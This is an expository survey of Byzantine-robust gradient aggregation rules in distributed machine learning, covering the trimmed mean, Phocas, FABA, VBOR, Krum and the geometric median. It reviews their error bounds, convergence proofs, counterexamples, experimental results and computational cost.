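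The bounds depend heavily on how they are proved, as mean around median shows. It differs from Phocas only in its centre, and the proof is the same apart from some rounding, yet its bound at f = 6 is 140V instead of 22.4V. Most of that gap comes from the cruder bound on the median.

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning*, adapted both proofs to fixed vectors. Their bounds measure the distance to the honest mean and scale with ζ, the largest distance of any honest vector from that mean:

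- trimmed mean: squared error at most 2α(1 − α)/(1 − 2α)² · ζ²
- Phocas: squared error at most [4 + 12α(1 − α)/(1 − 2α)²] · ζ²

The trimmed mean's bound now vanishes when there are no Byzantine workers, as it should, but the 4 in Phocas's bound remains. In the example, ζ is 1.5 and α is 0.2, so the bounds allow errors of 1.41 for the trimmed mean and 4.58 for Phocas. The largest errors an attacker can actually cause are 0.5 and 1, respectively. Phocas's worst case is therefore worse in this example, but the difference is smaller than the one between the bounds. A few months earlier, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) had proved a guarantee for the trimmed mean relative to the spread of the honest vectors, also starting with one coordinate.

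### Is the guarantee free of the dimension?

Xie and colleagues describe their guarantees as dimension-free, since d appears in neither formula. As with the median rules, it is hidden in V. Yin and colleagues calculate V for a simple case, linear regression with d features that are each +1 or −1 at random. The gradient from one data point then has variance

(d − 1)·‖x − x*‖² + d·σ²

where x* is the best model and σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels. At a given distance from the best model, doubling the number of features roughly doubles V.

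The claim is correct in the narrower sense that, with V held fixed, the bounds of Xie and colleagues do not grow with d, whereas the trimmed-mean bound of Yin and colleagues does. But the two papers make different assumptions about the data. Xie and colleagues assume that every worker draws new data in every round, so the gradient errors in a round are independent of the current model. Yin and colleagues give each worker s data points at the start, which it reuses in every round. The model then depends on the same data that produce the gradient errors, so their proof has to cover every model in the parameter space at once. This requires a bounded parameter space and adds a factor of about √d.

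In return, they obtain rates that say how the final error falls as the data grow. For a strongly convex cost, one that curves upwards at least as steeply as some fixed parabola, the distance from the best model is of the order

- trimmed mean: α/√s + 1/√(sn)
- coordinate-wise median: α/√s + 1/√(sn) + 1/s

if one leaves out constants, logarithms and d. The error of a single worker is of order 1/√s, and that of all the data pooled is of order 1/√(sn). The term α/√s is the price of the Byzantine workers. Yin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid the terms α/√s and 1/√(sn), so the trimmed mean has the best possible dependence on α, s and n.

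The median has an extra term because the median of skewed gradients differs from their mean, even after each worker has averaged over its data. This term no longer matters once s is roughly as large as n or larger.

One of their experiments used 40 workers, two of them Byzantine, with 1,500 images each. With these numbers, the trimmed mean's rate is (0.05 + 0.16)/√s, about a fifth of the error of a single worker. A quarter of this comes from the attackers and the rest from ordinary sampling.

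Yin and colleagues need stronger assumptions than Xie and colleagues do. For the trimmed mean, each partial derivative must be sub-exponential, which means that the probability of a large deviation falls off at least exponentially. Their key inequality shows why. If the average of the honest workers is off by at most t, and no single honest worker is off by more than r, the error of the trimmed mean in that coordinate is at most

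(t + 3βr)/(1 − 2β), with β = b/n

With such light tails, the worst of many honest workers is only slightly worse than a typical one, so r stays small and the error caused by attackers is proportional to β. The theorem for the median instead assumes limits on the variance and skewness of the gradients.

Xie and colleagues assume only a finite variance, and their bound grows with √α instead of α. At α = 0.05, √α is about 0.22. Some such loss is unavoidable under the weaker assumption. A fraction α of the honest values can lie as far as 1/√α standard deviations from the mean without exceeding the variance limit, and dropping them as outliers shifts the result by up to √α standard deviations.

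Neither paper solves the problem of large models. Yin and colleagues' full bound for the trimmed mean contains a factor of d, the number of parameters, while their lower bound for any algorithm contains only √d, and only in the sampling term. They note that their bound's dependence on d may not be optimal. Their theorem for the median also requires more than 4d workers. Logistic regression on MNIST has 7,850 parameters, so the theorem would apply only with over 31,000 workers, and the experiment had 40.

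### Convergence, and the error that remains

The 2017 definition of resilience required a rule's output to point roughly along the true gradient g, which rules could guarantee only while the gradient was large compared with the noise. Xie and colleagues instead called a rule Δ-resilient if the expected squared distance between its output and g is at most Δ. Their bounds give the value of Δ. The new definition has no condition on the noise, but the noise still causes a permanent error at the end of training.

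Let μ and L be the smallest and largest curvature of a strongly convex cost function Q. With a constant learning rate γ of at most 2/(μ + L), the model after T rounds satisfies

E‖x_T − x*‖ ≤ (1 − γμL/(μ + L))^T · ‖x₀ − x*‖ + (μ + L)/(μL) · √Δ

The influence of the starting point shrinks by a constant factor each round, but the last term does not shrink. In the theorem as printed, the last term contains a factor γ, which would mean that a small enough learning rate removes the error, but the geometric series in the proof cancels that factor. A smaller learning rate makes each wrong step shorter but also slows the recovery from it.

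For a loss that curves equally in every direction, with μ = L = 1, 20 workers and b = f = 6, the remaining distance to the minimum is at most 3.5√V for the trimmed mean, 9.5√V for Phocas and 42√V for Krum. Larger mini-batches reduce V and so lower these bounds.

For smooth costs that need not be convex, such as those of neural networks, the guarantee concerns the gradient. If γ is at most 1/L, then

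average of E‖∇Q(xₜ)‖² over T rounds ≤ 2(Q(x₀) − Q(x*))/(γT) + Δ

Training thus reaches models where the gradient norm is about √Δ, which is 1.75√V for the trimmed mean and 4.7√V for Phocas. The theorem does not guarantee progress below that norm.

An example from Dong and colleagues shows that the remaining error is real. Three workers, one of them Byzantine, train a model with a single parameter w, whose best value is 0. Each honest gradient is w − σ or w + σ with equal probability, and the Byzantine worker always sends w − σ. With b = 1, both the trimmed mean and Phocas return the value that at least two of the three workers sent. This is w − σ in three rounds out of four, so the returned gradient averages w − σ/2 and the model settles around σ/2 instead of 0. In any single round, the false value looks the same as an honest one. More rounds of training do not remove the error, although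 the theorem's limit of 5.7σ for this case overstates it more than tenfold.

### What the experiments found

Yin and colleagues tested an attack that used false gradients of ordinary size. Their Byzantine workers followed the protocol but trained on MNIST images with each label y replaced by 9 − y. The table gives the final test accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Workers (Byzantine) | Average, no faults | Average | Median | Trimmed mean |
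|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40 (2) | 88.0 | 76.8 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Convolutional network | 10 (1) | 94.3 | 77.3 | 87.4 | 90.7 |

When one worker in ten had mislabelled data, the plain average lost 17 points of accuracy. The trimmed mean recovered most of this but remained 3.6 points below the fault-free run. Yin and colleagues also tested a version with a single round of communication, in which each worker fully trains a model on its own and the server takes the coordinate-wise median of the finished models. With one worker in ten trained on random labels, this reached 89.0%, against 83.7% for averaging the models and 91.8% without faults. They could prove its accuracy only for quadratic loss functions.

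Xie and colleagues used much cruder faults. They repeated the four from their earlier paper, with the same 20 workers and the same two image tasks.

| Fault | Multi-Krum | Trimmed mean | Phocas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 6 workers | slightly slower | slightly slower | unaffected |
| Omniscient, 6 workers | slightly behind | bad solution | unaffected |
| Bit-flip, 1,000 coordinates | fails | works | works |
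| Gambler, one server | fails | works, slightly ahead of Phocas | works |

Under the Gaussian fault, about three of the six false values land far above the honest ones and about three far below. With b = 6, the trimmed mean drops all six false values and about three honest values from each end, so it loses information evenly from both sides. Phocas drops the six false values and averages the 14 honest ones, as in the first row of the worked example.

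The omniscient fault puts all six Byzantine values on the same side of the honest ones. Where the honest sum is positive, they are the lowest values in the column. The trimmed mean with b = 6 removes them and the six highest honest values, then averages the eight lowest of the 14 honest values. For bell-shaped noise, that average lies about 0.65 standard deviations below the honest mean. Wherever the honest mean is smaller than this shift, the update moves in the wrong direction.

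The failure looks more like the result of a bias than of the larger variance that Xie and colleagues blame, because the shift opposes the honest gradient in every coordinate and every round. The shift is also slightly larger than the one that made the coordinate-wise median fail under the same fault. Phocas measures distances from the shifted centre, and the false values are about 10²⁰ times too far away to be included, so it returns the mean of the honest values.

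The bit-flip fault makes one of the 20 values in each affected column enormous. Both rules drop that value, and a single false value shifts the sorted list by only one place, so the trimmed mean hardly changes.

Against the gambler attack, the trimmed mean did slightly better than Phocas. Xie and colleagues had set b to 8, although most columns contained no false values, and they suggest that this poor estimate made Phocas behave unpredictably. A calculation supports their explanation. With normally distributed noise, no false values, many workers and b at 40% of n, the trimmed mean has about 1.4 times the variance of the plain average and Phocas about 2.0 times, even though Phocas averages three times as many values. This is because Phocas selects the values nearest the trimmed mean, so nearly four fifths of any error in the trimmed mean carries over into its result.

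This account is incomplete for real gradients, whose distribution is not bell-shaped. In runs without faults, Phocas learned as fast as plain averaging, while the trimmed mean was slightly slower. The difference narrowed as the mini-batches grew.

Under the gambler fault, changing b made little difference to the accuracy of either rule. But the comparison used the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, so it would not show whether a model learned well and then lost its accuracy.

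### Which rule to use

Xie and colleagues recommend the trimmed mean for most applications. It needs less computation than Phocas, although both need little more than averaging. The researchers again discount the omniscient fault as impractical, but they recommend Phocas for anyone who wants protection against the worst attacks.

The second recommendation goes further than the evidence. None of the four faults placed false values near the honest ones, where Phocas is weaker than the trimmed mean. An attacker who knows the rule can do more harm with such values than with extremely large ones. Suppose again that the omniscient experiment's 20 workers have bell-shaped noise, but that the six attackers send values about 1.75 standard deviations below the honest mean instead of astronomically large ones. Phocas with b = 6 then keeps five of the six false values and shifts by nearly one standard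 deviation, compared with 0.65 for the trimmed mean.

The two rules differed less clearly in later tests by other researchers. Dong and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 30 workers, five of them Byzantine, all with data from the same distribution. The attackers reversed their vectors, sent Gaussian noise, or all copied one honest worker. The trimmed mean and Phocas both performed well in all three cases, while the plain average failed under the reversal and the noise. In a regression task with mini-batches of one, where the attackers reversed and tripled their vectors, both rules accumulated excess loss at a steady rate throughout training, as one would expect from a permanent error.

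The trimmed mean has remained the more widely used of the two. Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Inference*, chose it to protect a system that combines the predictions of 17 models, up to four of them corrupted. It raised accuracy under the worst of five attacks from 47.4% to 67.0% on one image data set, but by a percentage point or less on two others. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), a study of hospitals that train a model together, lists the trimmed mean but not Phocas among the six robust rules in its background section.

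## 2019 and 2020: removing the farthest vectors with FABA and VBOR

The trimmed mean and Phocas process each coordinate separately. In 2019 Xia and colleagues proposed FABA (Fast Aggregation against Byzantine Attacks), which evaluates whole vectors, as Krum does, but compares each one only with the average rather than with every other vector. The method is based on the observations that honest gradients computed from similar data do not differ much, and that a false vector must be far from them to do much harm. The server can therefore tolerate false vectors close to the honest ones and only has to find the remote ones.

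### FABA step by step

In each round of training, the server does the following:

1. It computes the average of the vectors it still holds.
2. It removes the vector farthest from that average.
3. It repeats these two steps until it has removed f vectors.
4. It returns the average of the n − f vectors that remain.

The five vectors used earlier, (1, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2), (4, 4) and the false (−18, −18), have an average of (−2, −2). The false vector is 22.6 from this average, and the next farthest, (4, 4), is 8.5 from it. FABA therefore removes the false vector and returns the honest mean (2, 2), as Multi-Krum did with m = 4.

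The server recomputes the average after each removal, which matters when there are several attackers. Suppose eight honest workers send 0 and two attackers send 10 and 100. The average is 11, so the false 10 is the value closest to it. Once FABA removes the 100, the average of the other nine values is about 1.1, and the 10 is now the farthest from it.

The paper's pseudocode mistakenly removes one vector too few whenever αn is a whole number, because it counts removals from k = 1 and continues only while k < αn. In the ten-worker example, it would stop after removing the 100 and leave the 10 in the average. The proofs assume the full number of removals, as do later definitions, including those in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) and *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning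 Attacks* (2026), which applies FABA in networks without a server.

### The main lemma

Let ε be the largest distance between an honest vector and the honest mean. By the lemma, when FABA finishes, either every vector it removed was false, or every vector it kept lies within ε/(1 − 2α) of the honest mean.

For the proof, let l be the distance between the mean of the honest vectors and the mean of the false vectors. The average of all n vectors lies on the line between these two points, at distance αl from the honest mean and (1 − α)l from the false mean.

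Suppose first that l is greater than ε/(1 − 2α). Rearranging gives

(1 − α)l > αl + ε

The right-hand side is an upper bound on the distance from the overall average to any honest vector, because the honest mean is αl away and each honest vector is within ε of that mean. The left-hand side is the distance from the overall average to the mean of the false vectors, and at least one false vector must be as far away as their mean. The farthest vector is therefore false, and FABA removes it.

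If l is at most ε/(1 − 2α), FABA may remove an honest vector. When it does, that vector was the farthest, so all the others lie within αl + ε of the overall average. The overall average is itself αl from the honest mean, which puts every vector within

2αl + ε ≤ 2αε/(1 − 2α) + ε = ε/(1 − 2α)

of the honest mean. The published proof puts them within l at this point, which doesn't follow, since a single false vector can be farther out than the mean of the false vectors. The final bound is correct all the same.

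The same argument applies to later removals. As long as FABA removes only false vectors, the honest mean does not change and the share of false vectors falls, which tightens the bound. Once FABA removes an honest vector, all the remaining vectors are inside the ball, and further removals cannot change that.

The radius is 1.33ε when one worker in eight is Byzantine, 2ε for one in four and 5ε for two in five. It never falls below ε, and every honest vector is already within ε of the honest mean, so the lemma cannot show that FABA does better than a single honest worker. Xia and colleagues had made the same complaint about Krum. Peng and colleagues later proved a bound on the output that shrinks to zero as α does, but only for α below one third.

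### A case where FABA removes the wrong values

Three honest workers send 0, 0.1 and 1, and two attackers both send −2.7. The honest mean is 0.37.

| Values held | Average | Distance of −2.7 | Farthest value | Its distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.7, −2.7, 0, 0.1, 1 | −0.86 | 1.84 | 1 | 1.86 |
| −2.7, −2.7, 0, 0.1 | −1.325 | 1.375 | 0.1 | 1.425 |
| −2.7, −2.7, 0 | −1.8 | | | |

FABA removes two honest values and returns −1.8, an error of 2.17. The plain average of all five values has an error of 1.23, and the median, which here equals the trimmed mean, has an error of 0.37. The lemma still holds because the false values lie 3.07 from the honest mean, inside the radius of 3.17 given by ε = 0.63 and α = 0.4.

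The attackers have to choose their values carefully. If they send −2.9 instead, FABA removes both false values and returns exactly 0.37. The outcome changes at −2.8, where the distance between the two means equals the lemma's radius.

Two of the three remaining values in this example are false. FABA keeps n − f vectors, so if all f false ones remain, they outnumber the honest ones whenever α exceeds one third. When α is below one third, most of the remaining vectors are always honest, but the attackers can still shift the result.

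Attackers can shift the result less when the noise is spread evenly over many coordinates, because honest vectors then deviate from their mean almost at right angles to whatever direction the attackers choose. Identical false vectors escape removal only if they lie within about ε/√(1 − 2α) of that mean. For nine attackers among 32 workers, this limit is 1.5ε instead of the lemma's 2.3ε, and nine false vectors just inside it shift the result by roughly 0.6ε.

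### What convergence requires

Xia and colleagues concluded that the gradient of the cost converges to zero with probability one. They make the usual assumptions of a smooth cost, a learning rate that falls at a suitable pace, and gradients from honest workers that are correct on average. They also assume that the gradient points sufficiently outward far from the origin, which keeps the parameters from drifting away.

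The condition specific to FABA is that ε stays below a small constant times the length of the gradient. By the lemma, the result may be off by ε/(1 − 2α), so it is certain to point in a useful direction only if that error is smaller than ‖g‖. At α = 0.3, this means ε < 0.4‖g‖. As with Krum, the condition fails close to a minimum, so the theorem is best read as guaranteeing that training reaches a region where the gradient is about as long as the possible error.

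Xia and colleagues considered their condition much easier to satisfy than Krum's, whose permitted noise depends on the number of parameters. But ε also depends on the number of parameters, because when the noise is spread over many coordinates, an honest vector's distance from the mean is close to √V. FABA does have a smaller constant: with 32 workers and nine attackers, its condition is roughly 2.3√V < ‖g‖, compared with 19.4√V < ‖g‖ for Krum.

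A small ε also requires similar data on all workers and large enough mini-batches. Both conditions are realistic when one operator randomly distributes a common data set among the workers. Honest workers that hold private data may compute very different gradients, and Xia and colleagues left that case to future work.

FABA's user must also choose how many vectors to remove. Removing too few can leave an arbitrarily large false vector in the average. Removing too many is safer because the lemma's bound still holds, but each extra removal may discard an honest worker's gradient. Xia and colleagues suggested starting with few removals and increasing the number when there seem to be more attackers, but they gave no test for when to do so. In federated learning, many devices train a model on data they keep to themselves. *Defend Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* points out that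 the number of attackers is hard to estimate in this setting because the share of Byzantine participants changes from round to round.

### One false value in every vector

Both papers on FABA quote the coordinate-corruption model of *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, but the lemma relies on the stronger assumption that n − f vectors are intact in every coordinate. FABA therefore has no dimensional Byzantine resilience, and the diagonal pattern from the median papers defeats it.

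In the earlier example of this pattern, with five workers and one value of −100 in each vector, all five vectors are equally far from the average. FABA with f = 1 therefore removes an arbitrary one. Like Multi-Krum with m = 4, it then returns a vector with −24.25 in four coordinates and 1 in the fifth. The scalar product of this vector with the true gradient is −96, so the server moves the model uphill.

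Removing more vectors does not help. With f = 2, three vectors remain, and each remaining false value has a weight of one third in its coordinate's average instead of one quarter. The result is −32.7 in three coordinates and 1 in the other two. With 32 workers and nine removals, 23 coordinates would still contain a false value.

### VBOR: a single pass with the standard deviation

In 2020 Xia and colleagues added a second rule for systems with very many workers, where recomputing the average after every removal becomes expensive. VBOR (Variance Based Outlier Removal) removes all its outliers at once. The server computes the average μ of the n vectors and their standard deviation σ, where

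σ² = (‖v₁ − μ‖² + … + ‖vₙ − μ‖²)/n

It then keeps every vector whose distance from μ is at most σ, and returns the average of those.

This needs no estimate of f, because the false vectors themselves widen σ by a predictable amount. Suppose the honest vectors nearly coincide and the false ones all sit together at a great distance L from them. The average then lies αL from the honest vectors and (1 − α)L from the false ones, and σ is √(α(1 − α))·L. As long as α is below one half, σ falls between the two distances:

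αL < √(α(1 − α))·L < (1 − α)L

With nine attackers among 32 workers, the three values are 0.28L, 0.45L and 0.72L. For any L, VBOR removes the false vectors and keeps the honest ones.

VBOR does less well when nobody attacks. Since σ² is the average squared distance from μ, some vectors always lie beyond σ unless all are equally far from μ. The four honest vectors of the running example have a σ of 1.73 on their own. VBOR drops (4, 4), which is 2.83 from their mean, and returns (1.33, 1.33) instead of (2, 2). When the false vector (−18, −18) is added, σ rises to 11.4 and VBOR returns (2, 2). If the noise is bell-shaped and there are no outliers, VBOR discards about a third of the vectors in one dimension and about half in many dimensions.

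Xia and colleagues acknowledged that VBOR may discard honest gradients and so converge more slowly than FABA. They proposed widening the limit to c·σ when few workers are Byzantine. In the calculation above, however, the wider limit excludes the false vectors only if c is less than √((1 − α)/α), which is 2.6 for one attacker in eight and 1.6 for nine in 32. Choosing c therefore again requires estimating α.

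VBOR has a more serious weakness when the attackers send different vectors. In the earlier example with eight honest zeros and false values of 10 and 100, the average is 11 and σ is 29.8. VBOR removes the 100 but keeps the 10, which is only 1 away from the average, and returns 1.1. If the attackers send 10,000 and 100,000 instead, it returns 1,111. Two attackers out of ten can therefore move the result as far as they like, because the larger false value raises the average and σ enough for VBOR to keep the smaller one. FABA recomputes the average after removing the larger value, so it then removes the smaller one too and returns 0.

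The convergence proof for VBOR does not cover this case. The lemmas that bound the error assume that every false vector lies within σ of the average, but here only one of the two does. The proof also drops a factor of n between two steps. According to the printed proof, a false vector that passes the test lies within about 4ε plus one standard deviation of the correct gradients' mean. With the factor restored, this limit grows in proportion to the number of workers.

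### The 2019 experiments

Xia and colleagues first tested FABA on MNIST with 32 workers, nine of them Byzantine. The honest workers trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on mini-batches of four images. Each Byzantine worker filled its vector with random numbers between −0.25 and 0.25. The only other rule in the test was Krum. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Rule | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 5 | Epoch 10 |
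|---|---|---|---|---|
| FABA | 95.4 | 97.4 | 96.5 | 95.3 |
| Krum | 68.1 | 73.1 | 78.1 | 81.1 |

FABA's accuracy peaked in the second epoch and then fell two points, while Krum's was still rising when training ended. The paper does not discuss the decline. It also does not report accuracy for an attack-free run on MNIST, which would show whether FABA or the training settings caused the decline.

Most of the gap between FABA and Krum probably arises because each FABA step was based on 92 images and each Krum step on only four. If an epoch is one pass by all workers over the 60,000 training images, Krum's steps were based on fewer than 19,000 images in all ten epochs, while FABA's were based on about 43,000 in the first epoch. Mini-batches of four also make FABA's assumption that honest gradients lie close together less accurate, although this did not matter against such obvious noise.

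The noise was easy to detect because small random numbers in many coordinates add up to a long vector. A false vector is about 35 long for LeNet's roughly 60,000 parameters, and about 480 long for the 11 million parameters of ResNet-18, a larger image-recognition network. Honest gradients are normally far shorter. Multi-Krum with m = 23 would then select the same 23 honest vectors as FABA and return the same average. The experiment left out Multi-Krum, so it compared averaging many gradients with using one.

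Xia and colleagues justified testing only Krum by citing *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* for the claim that Krum and the median methods converge at similar rates. But Krum was among the slowest rules in that paper's Gaussian test, so a rule that outperforms Krum may not outperform mean around median or the geometric median.

The second test used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with eight workers, mini-batches of 32 and about 30% of the workers Byzantine. FABA stayed one or two epochs behind an attack-free run and ended with almost the same accuracy. Krum learned more slowly, ended with lower accuracy and had a much less stable loss. This test is better evidence for FABA than the MNIST test because it includes the attack-free run, but both tests used the same kind of noise as the attack.

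### The 2020 comparison

The second paper added the geometric median, VBOR and two more attacks to the comparison. In the wrong-label attack, Byzantine workers compute real gradients from data with randomly assigned labels. In the one-coordinate attack, which the paper calls "one bit", they replace one coordinate of a correct gradient with a random value. The third attack was Gaussian noise, as in the first paper. All workers used mini-batches of 64 and trained for 80 epochs.

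With two Byzantine workers out of eight, FABA and VBOR performed about as well as the attack-free run on both image tasks. The geometric median and Krum also withstood all three attacks, but they learned more slowly. The ranking was similar on MNIST with nine Byzantine workers out of 32. Mini-batch size explains why Krum was slower, but not why the geometric median was, because the geometric median uses all the vectors. It is also unclear why the geometric median was slower here when noise from six workers out of 20 did not slow it at all in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*.

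Xia and colleagues also varied the number of Byzantine workers. The table shows the best accuracy (%) reached during training on MNIST with eight workers.

| Attack | Rule | 1 Byzantine | 2 Byzantine | 3 Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | FABA | 99.11 | 99.15 | 99.09 |
| Gaussian noise | VBOR | 99.11 | 99.07 | 99.13 |
| Wrong labels | FABA | 99.07 | 99.05 | 99.10 |
| Wrong labels | VBOR | 99.09 | 99.04 | 99.10 |
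| One coordinate | FABA | 98.97 | 98.73 | 98.25 |
| One coordinate | VBOR | 98.87 | 98.64 | 98.35 |

They concluded that the share of Byzantine workers makes little difference. That is true of noise and wrong labels, but under the one-coordinate attack FABA's error rate rises from 1.03% to 1.75%. This is probably because a moderate change in one coordinate hardly alters a vector's distance from the average, so both rules often keep the altered vector. A coordinate-wise rule could discard the bad value and keep the rest, but the comparison didn't include one. The attack is also much milder than the diagonal pattern, because it leaves the honest workers' vectors intact. The table records only the best accuracy, so it would not show a decline like FABA's in 2019.

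Neither paper reports the accuracy of an undefended average under these attacks, so the accuracy figures do not show how much protection the rules provided. Against wrong labels, they may have provided very little. Peng and colleagues trained neural networks with ten workers, one of which had systematically swapped labels. When all workers drew their data from the same distribution, the plain average stayed close to the attack-free result on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. But Yin and colleagues had found that accuracy fell by 17 points when the same share of workers had wrong labels, so the effect seems to depend heavily on the training set-up.

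Dong and colleagues later added the missing baseline and compared FABA with more rules. In their digit-classification test, FABA performed well under the reversed gradients and the noise that made the plain average fail, but so did the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median, Krum, the trimmed mean and Phocas. The test confirms that FABA withstands simple attacks on similar data, but it does not show the large advantage that Xia and colleagues had measured.

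## What aggregation costs in operations and in training time, 2018 to 2026

In synchronous training, the workers wait while the server aggregates, so a slow rule delays every worker in every round. Researchers presented FABA, VBOR and the coordinate-wise rules as both fast and robust. Their speed in practice depends on the hardware and the code as well as the amount of arithmetic.

### Operations per round

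Averaging adds n values in each of d coordinates, which takes about n·d operations. The coordinate-wise rules can be computed by sorting the n values in each coordinate, which takes on the order of d·n·log n operations. For the median, *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* recommends a selection algorithm, which finds the k-th smallest value without sorting the rest. Computing the median this way takes about n·d operations on average.

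Xie and colleagues counted one selection for each of the n − 2b values that the server keeps for the trimmed mean, and used sorting instead when b is small. Two selections are enough, because they find the cutoffs for the b smallest and the b largest values, and the server can then add up everything in between. The trimmed mean therefore takes on the order of n·d operations for any b. Phocas adds one selection, by distance from the trimmed mean, and still takes on the order of n·d operations.

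The remaining rules compute distances between whole vectors. Each distance takes about 3d operations, because each coordinate needs a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition. VBOR needs n distances, while Krum and Multi-Krum need n(n − 1)/2, one for each pair of vectors. Weiszfeld's algorithm is the usual method for the geometric median. It computes the n distances from an estimated centre, moves the centre to a weighted average in which nearer vectors count for more, and repeats. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) runs 50 such passes per round, enough to make the remaining error negligible.

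| Rule | Order of the work per round | Distances for n = 32, f = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | n·d | none |
| Coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean, Phocas | n·d by selection, d·n·log n by sorting | none |
| VBOR | n·d | 32 |
| FABA | f·n·d | 252 |
| Krum, Multi-Krum | n²·d | 496 |
| Geometric median, 50 passes | 50·n·d | 1,600 |

Xia and colleagues give FABA's computational complexity as order n in the introduction of their 2020 paper and as order n² in two later passages. Which is correct depends on whether f grows with n. FABA computes n distances before the first removal, n − 1 before the second, and so on, for a total of f·n − f(f − 1)/2. If f is fixed, this total grows in proportion to n. If the Byzantine workers are a fixed fraction α of all workers, it grows with n², as Krum's does. For large n, FABA's total is then a fraction 1 − (1 − α)² of Krum's, which is 19% when one worker in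 ten is Byzantine and approaches 75% as α approaches one half.

### The 2020 timings

Xia and colleagues also timed the four rules in their 2020 comparison. The table gives the total time in seconds for 80 epochs, with nine Byzantine workers out of 32 on MNIST and two out of eight on CIFAR-10.

| Rule | MNIST, noise | MNIST, wrong labels | MNIST, one coordinate | CIFAR-10, noise | CIFAR-10, wrong labels | CIFAR-10, one coordinate |
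|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11,614 | 12,025 | 11,632 | 6,292 | 5,763 | 6,663 |
| Geometric median | 23,125 | 24,276 | 24,099 | 10,113 | 9,893 | 11,864 |
| FABA | 4,448 | 3,697 | 4,008 | 5,246 | 5,189 | 6,080 |
| VBOR | 3,214 | 3,265 | 3,333 | 5,165 | 5,344 | 6,036 |

With 32 workers, FABA finished about three times as fast as Krum and five to seven times as fast as the geometric median. With eight workers, Krum took only 10% to 20% longer than FABA, and VBOR had no clear advantage over FABA. Small gaps in this table are weak evidence that one rule is faster than another, because FABA's MNIST times differ by up to 20% from one attack to another even though it does the same amount of arithmetic under each.

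The comparison doesn't include plain averaging, so it cannot show how much time the defences add. If the runs differed only in their aggregation rule, though, it does give a lower limit on aggregation time. VBOR's whole run took 3,214 seconds in the MNIST noise test, so everything other than aggregation took at most that long in each run. Krum's aggregation then took at least 8,400 seconds, or 72% of its run, and FABA's took at least 28% of its run. The same calculation gives at least 18% for Krum on CIFAR-10.

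These differences do not match the operation counts. Krum computes 464 more distances per round than VBOR, and FABA computes 220 more, so Krum's extra time should be about twice FABA's. On MNIST it was 7 to 20 times as long, probably because the Krum code was less efficient. The totals therefore depend on the programming as well as the rules. They are also poor evidence of how long communication over a network would take, because all the workers shared four GPUs.

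### Measurements on other systems

Damaskinos and colleagues timed AGGREGATHOR on the CPUs of a 20-machine cluster, with 19 workers, no attackers and f set to 4. The model had 1.75 million parameters. Aggregation took 27% of the running time with Multi-Krum and 35% with the coordinate-wise median, even though the median needs fewer operations. It took 52% with Bulyan, a 2018 rule that first selects vectors by applying Krum or Multi-Krum repeatedly and then averages the values nearest the median in each coordinate.

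Multi-Krum took 19% longer than TensorFlow to reach half of TensorFlow's final accuracy, and Bulyan took 43% longer. Part of that delay comes from the surrounding software, since AGGREGATHOR was 7% slower than TensorFlow even when it only averaged. With up to six workers, every rule processed gradients as quickly as TensorFlow. The rules scaled better on ResNet-50, a much larger network, because computing the gradients took much longer than combining them. A higher f made Multi-Krum faster, since it has fewer neighbour distances to add up and fewer vectors to average, whereas FABA slows down as f rises.

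On a GPU, too, Multi-Krum can be faster than the median. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019), in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, filled between 7 and 39 vectors with random numbers and timed only the aggregation. Multi-Krum was faster than the median function of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, for up to 7 workers at 100,000 parameters, up to 15 at a million and up to 17 at ten million. With more workers, the growing number of pairs made it slower. The paper also introduced multi-Bulyan, which runs Bulyan on top of Multi-Krum, and described its cost as proportional to d, "like averaging". That description treats n as a constant, but the measured times of both Multi-Krum and multi-Bulyan grew with the square of n.

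*DETOX* (Rajput, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reduces the server's work by having the workers compute more. In its experiments, 45 workers, five of them Byzantine, were divided into groups of three that all compute the same gradient. The server takes a majority vote in each group and passes only the 15 winning gradients to a robust rule, which then has at most 105 pairs to compare instead of 990. Each worker processed 96 images per round instead of 32, yet rounds became up to three times as fast, so aggregation must have taken up a large part of each round. With DETOX and a median-based rule, training ResNet-18 to 90% accuracy took about a fifth of the time it took with the coordinate-wise median alone. The server must own the data, because it has to give the same images to several workers.

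Guerraoui, Guirguis and colleagues (2020) measured the overhead of *Garfield*, a library that adds robust rules to TensorFlow and PyTorch. Communication accounted for more than 75% of the added running time and robust aggregation for only 11%. Garfield can also replicate the server to guard against a Byzantine one, which multiplies the traffic, so these proportions may not hold for a single trusted server.

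Robust aggregation can save communication time. AGGREGATHOR could use a fast network protocol that does not resend lost data, because its aggregation rule handles a damaged gradient like any other false vector. When the network lost 10% of its packets, AGGREGATHOR reached 30% accuracy more than six times as fast as TensorFlow with its standard protocol.

### Sorting, memory and large models

Multi-Krum can run faster than the median on a GPU because computing distances means applying the same multiplications and additions to many numbers at once, which GPUs are built to do. In the selection algorithm used to find a median, each comparison depends on the values found so far. Coordinates that a GPU processes together therefore need different steps, and some have to wait for others.

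The code can affect aggregation time more than either the hardware or the rule. *SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports aggregation times on a CPU with ten workers and about 10,000 parameters. Krum took 7 milliseconds per round, Multi-Krum 8, the coordinate-wise median 29, the geometric median 76 and the trimmed mean 406. One sort per coordinate is enough to compute either the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean, so the rules themselves cannot explain the fourteenfold difference between them. The trimmed mean took about 41 microseconds per coordinate, far longer than a processor needs to sort ten numbers, so the program probably handled the coordinates one at a time in a slow loop.

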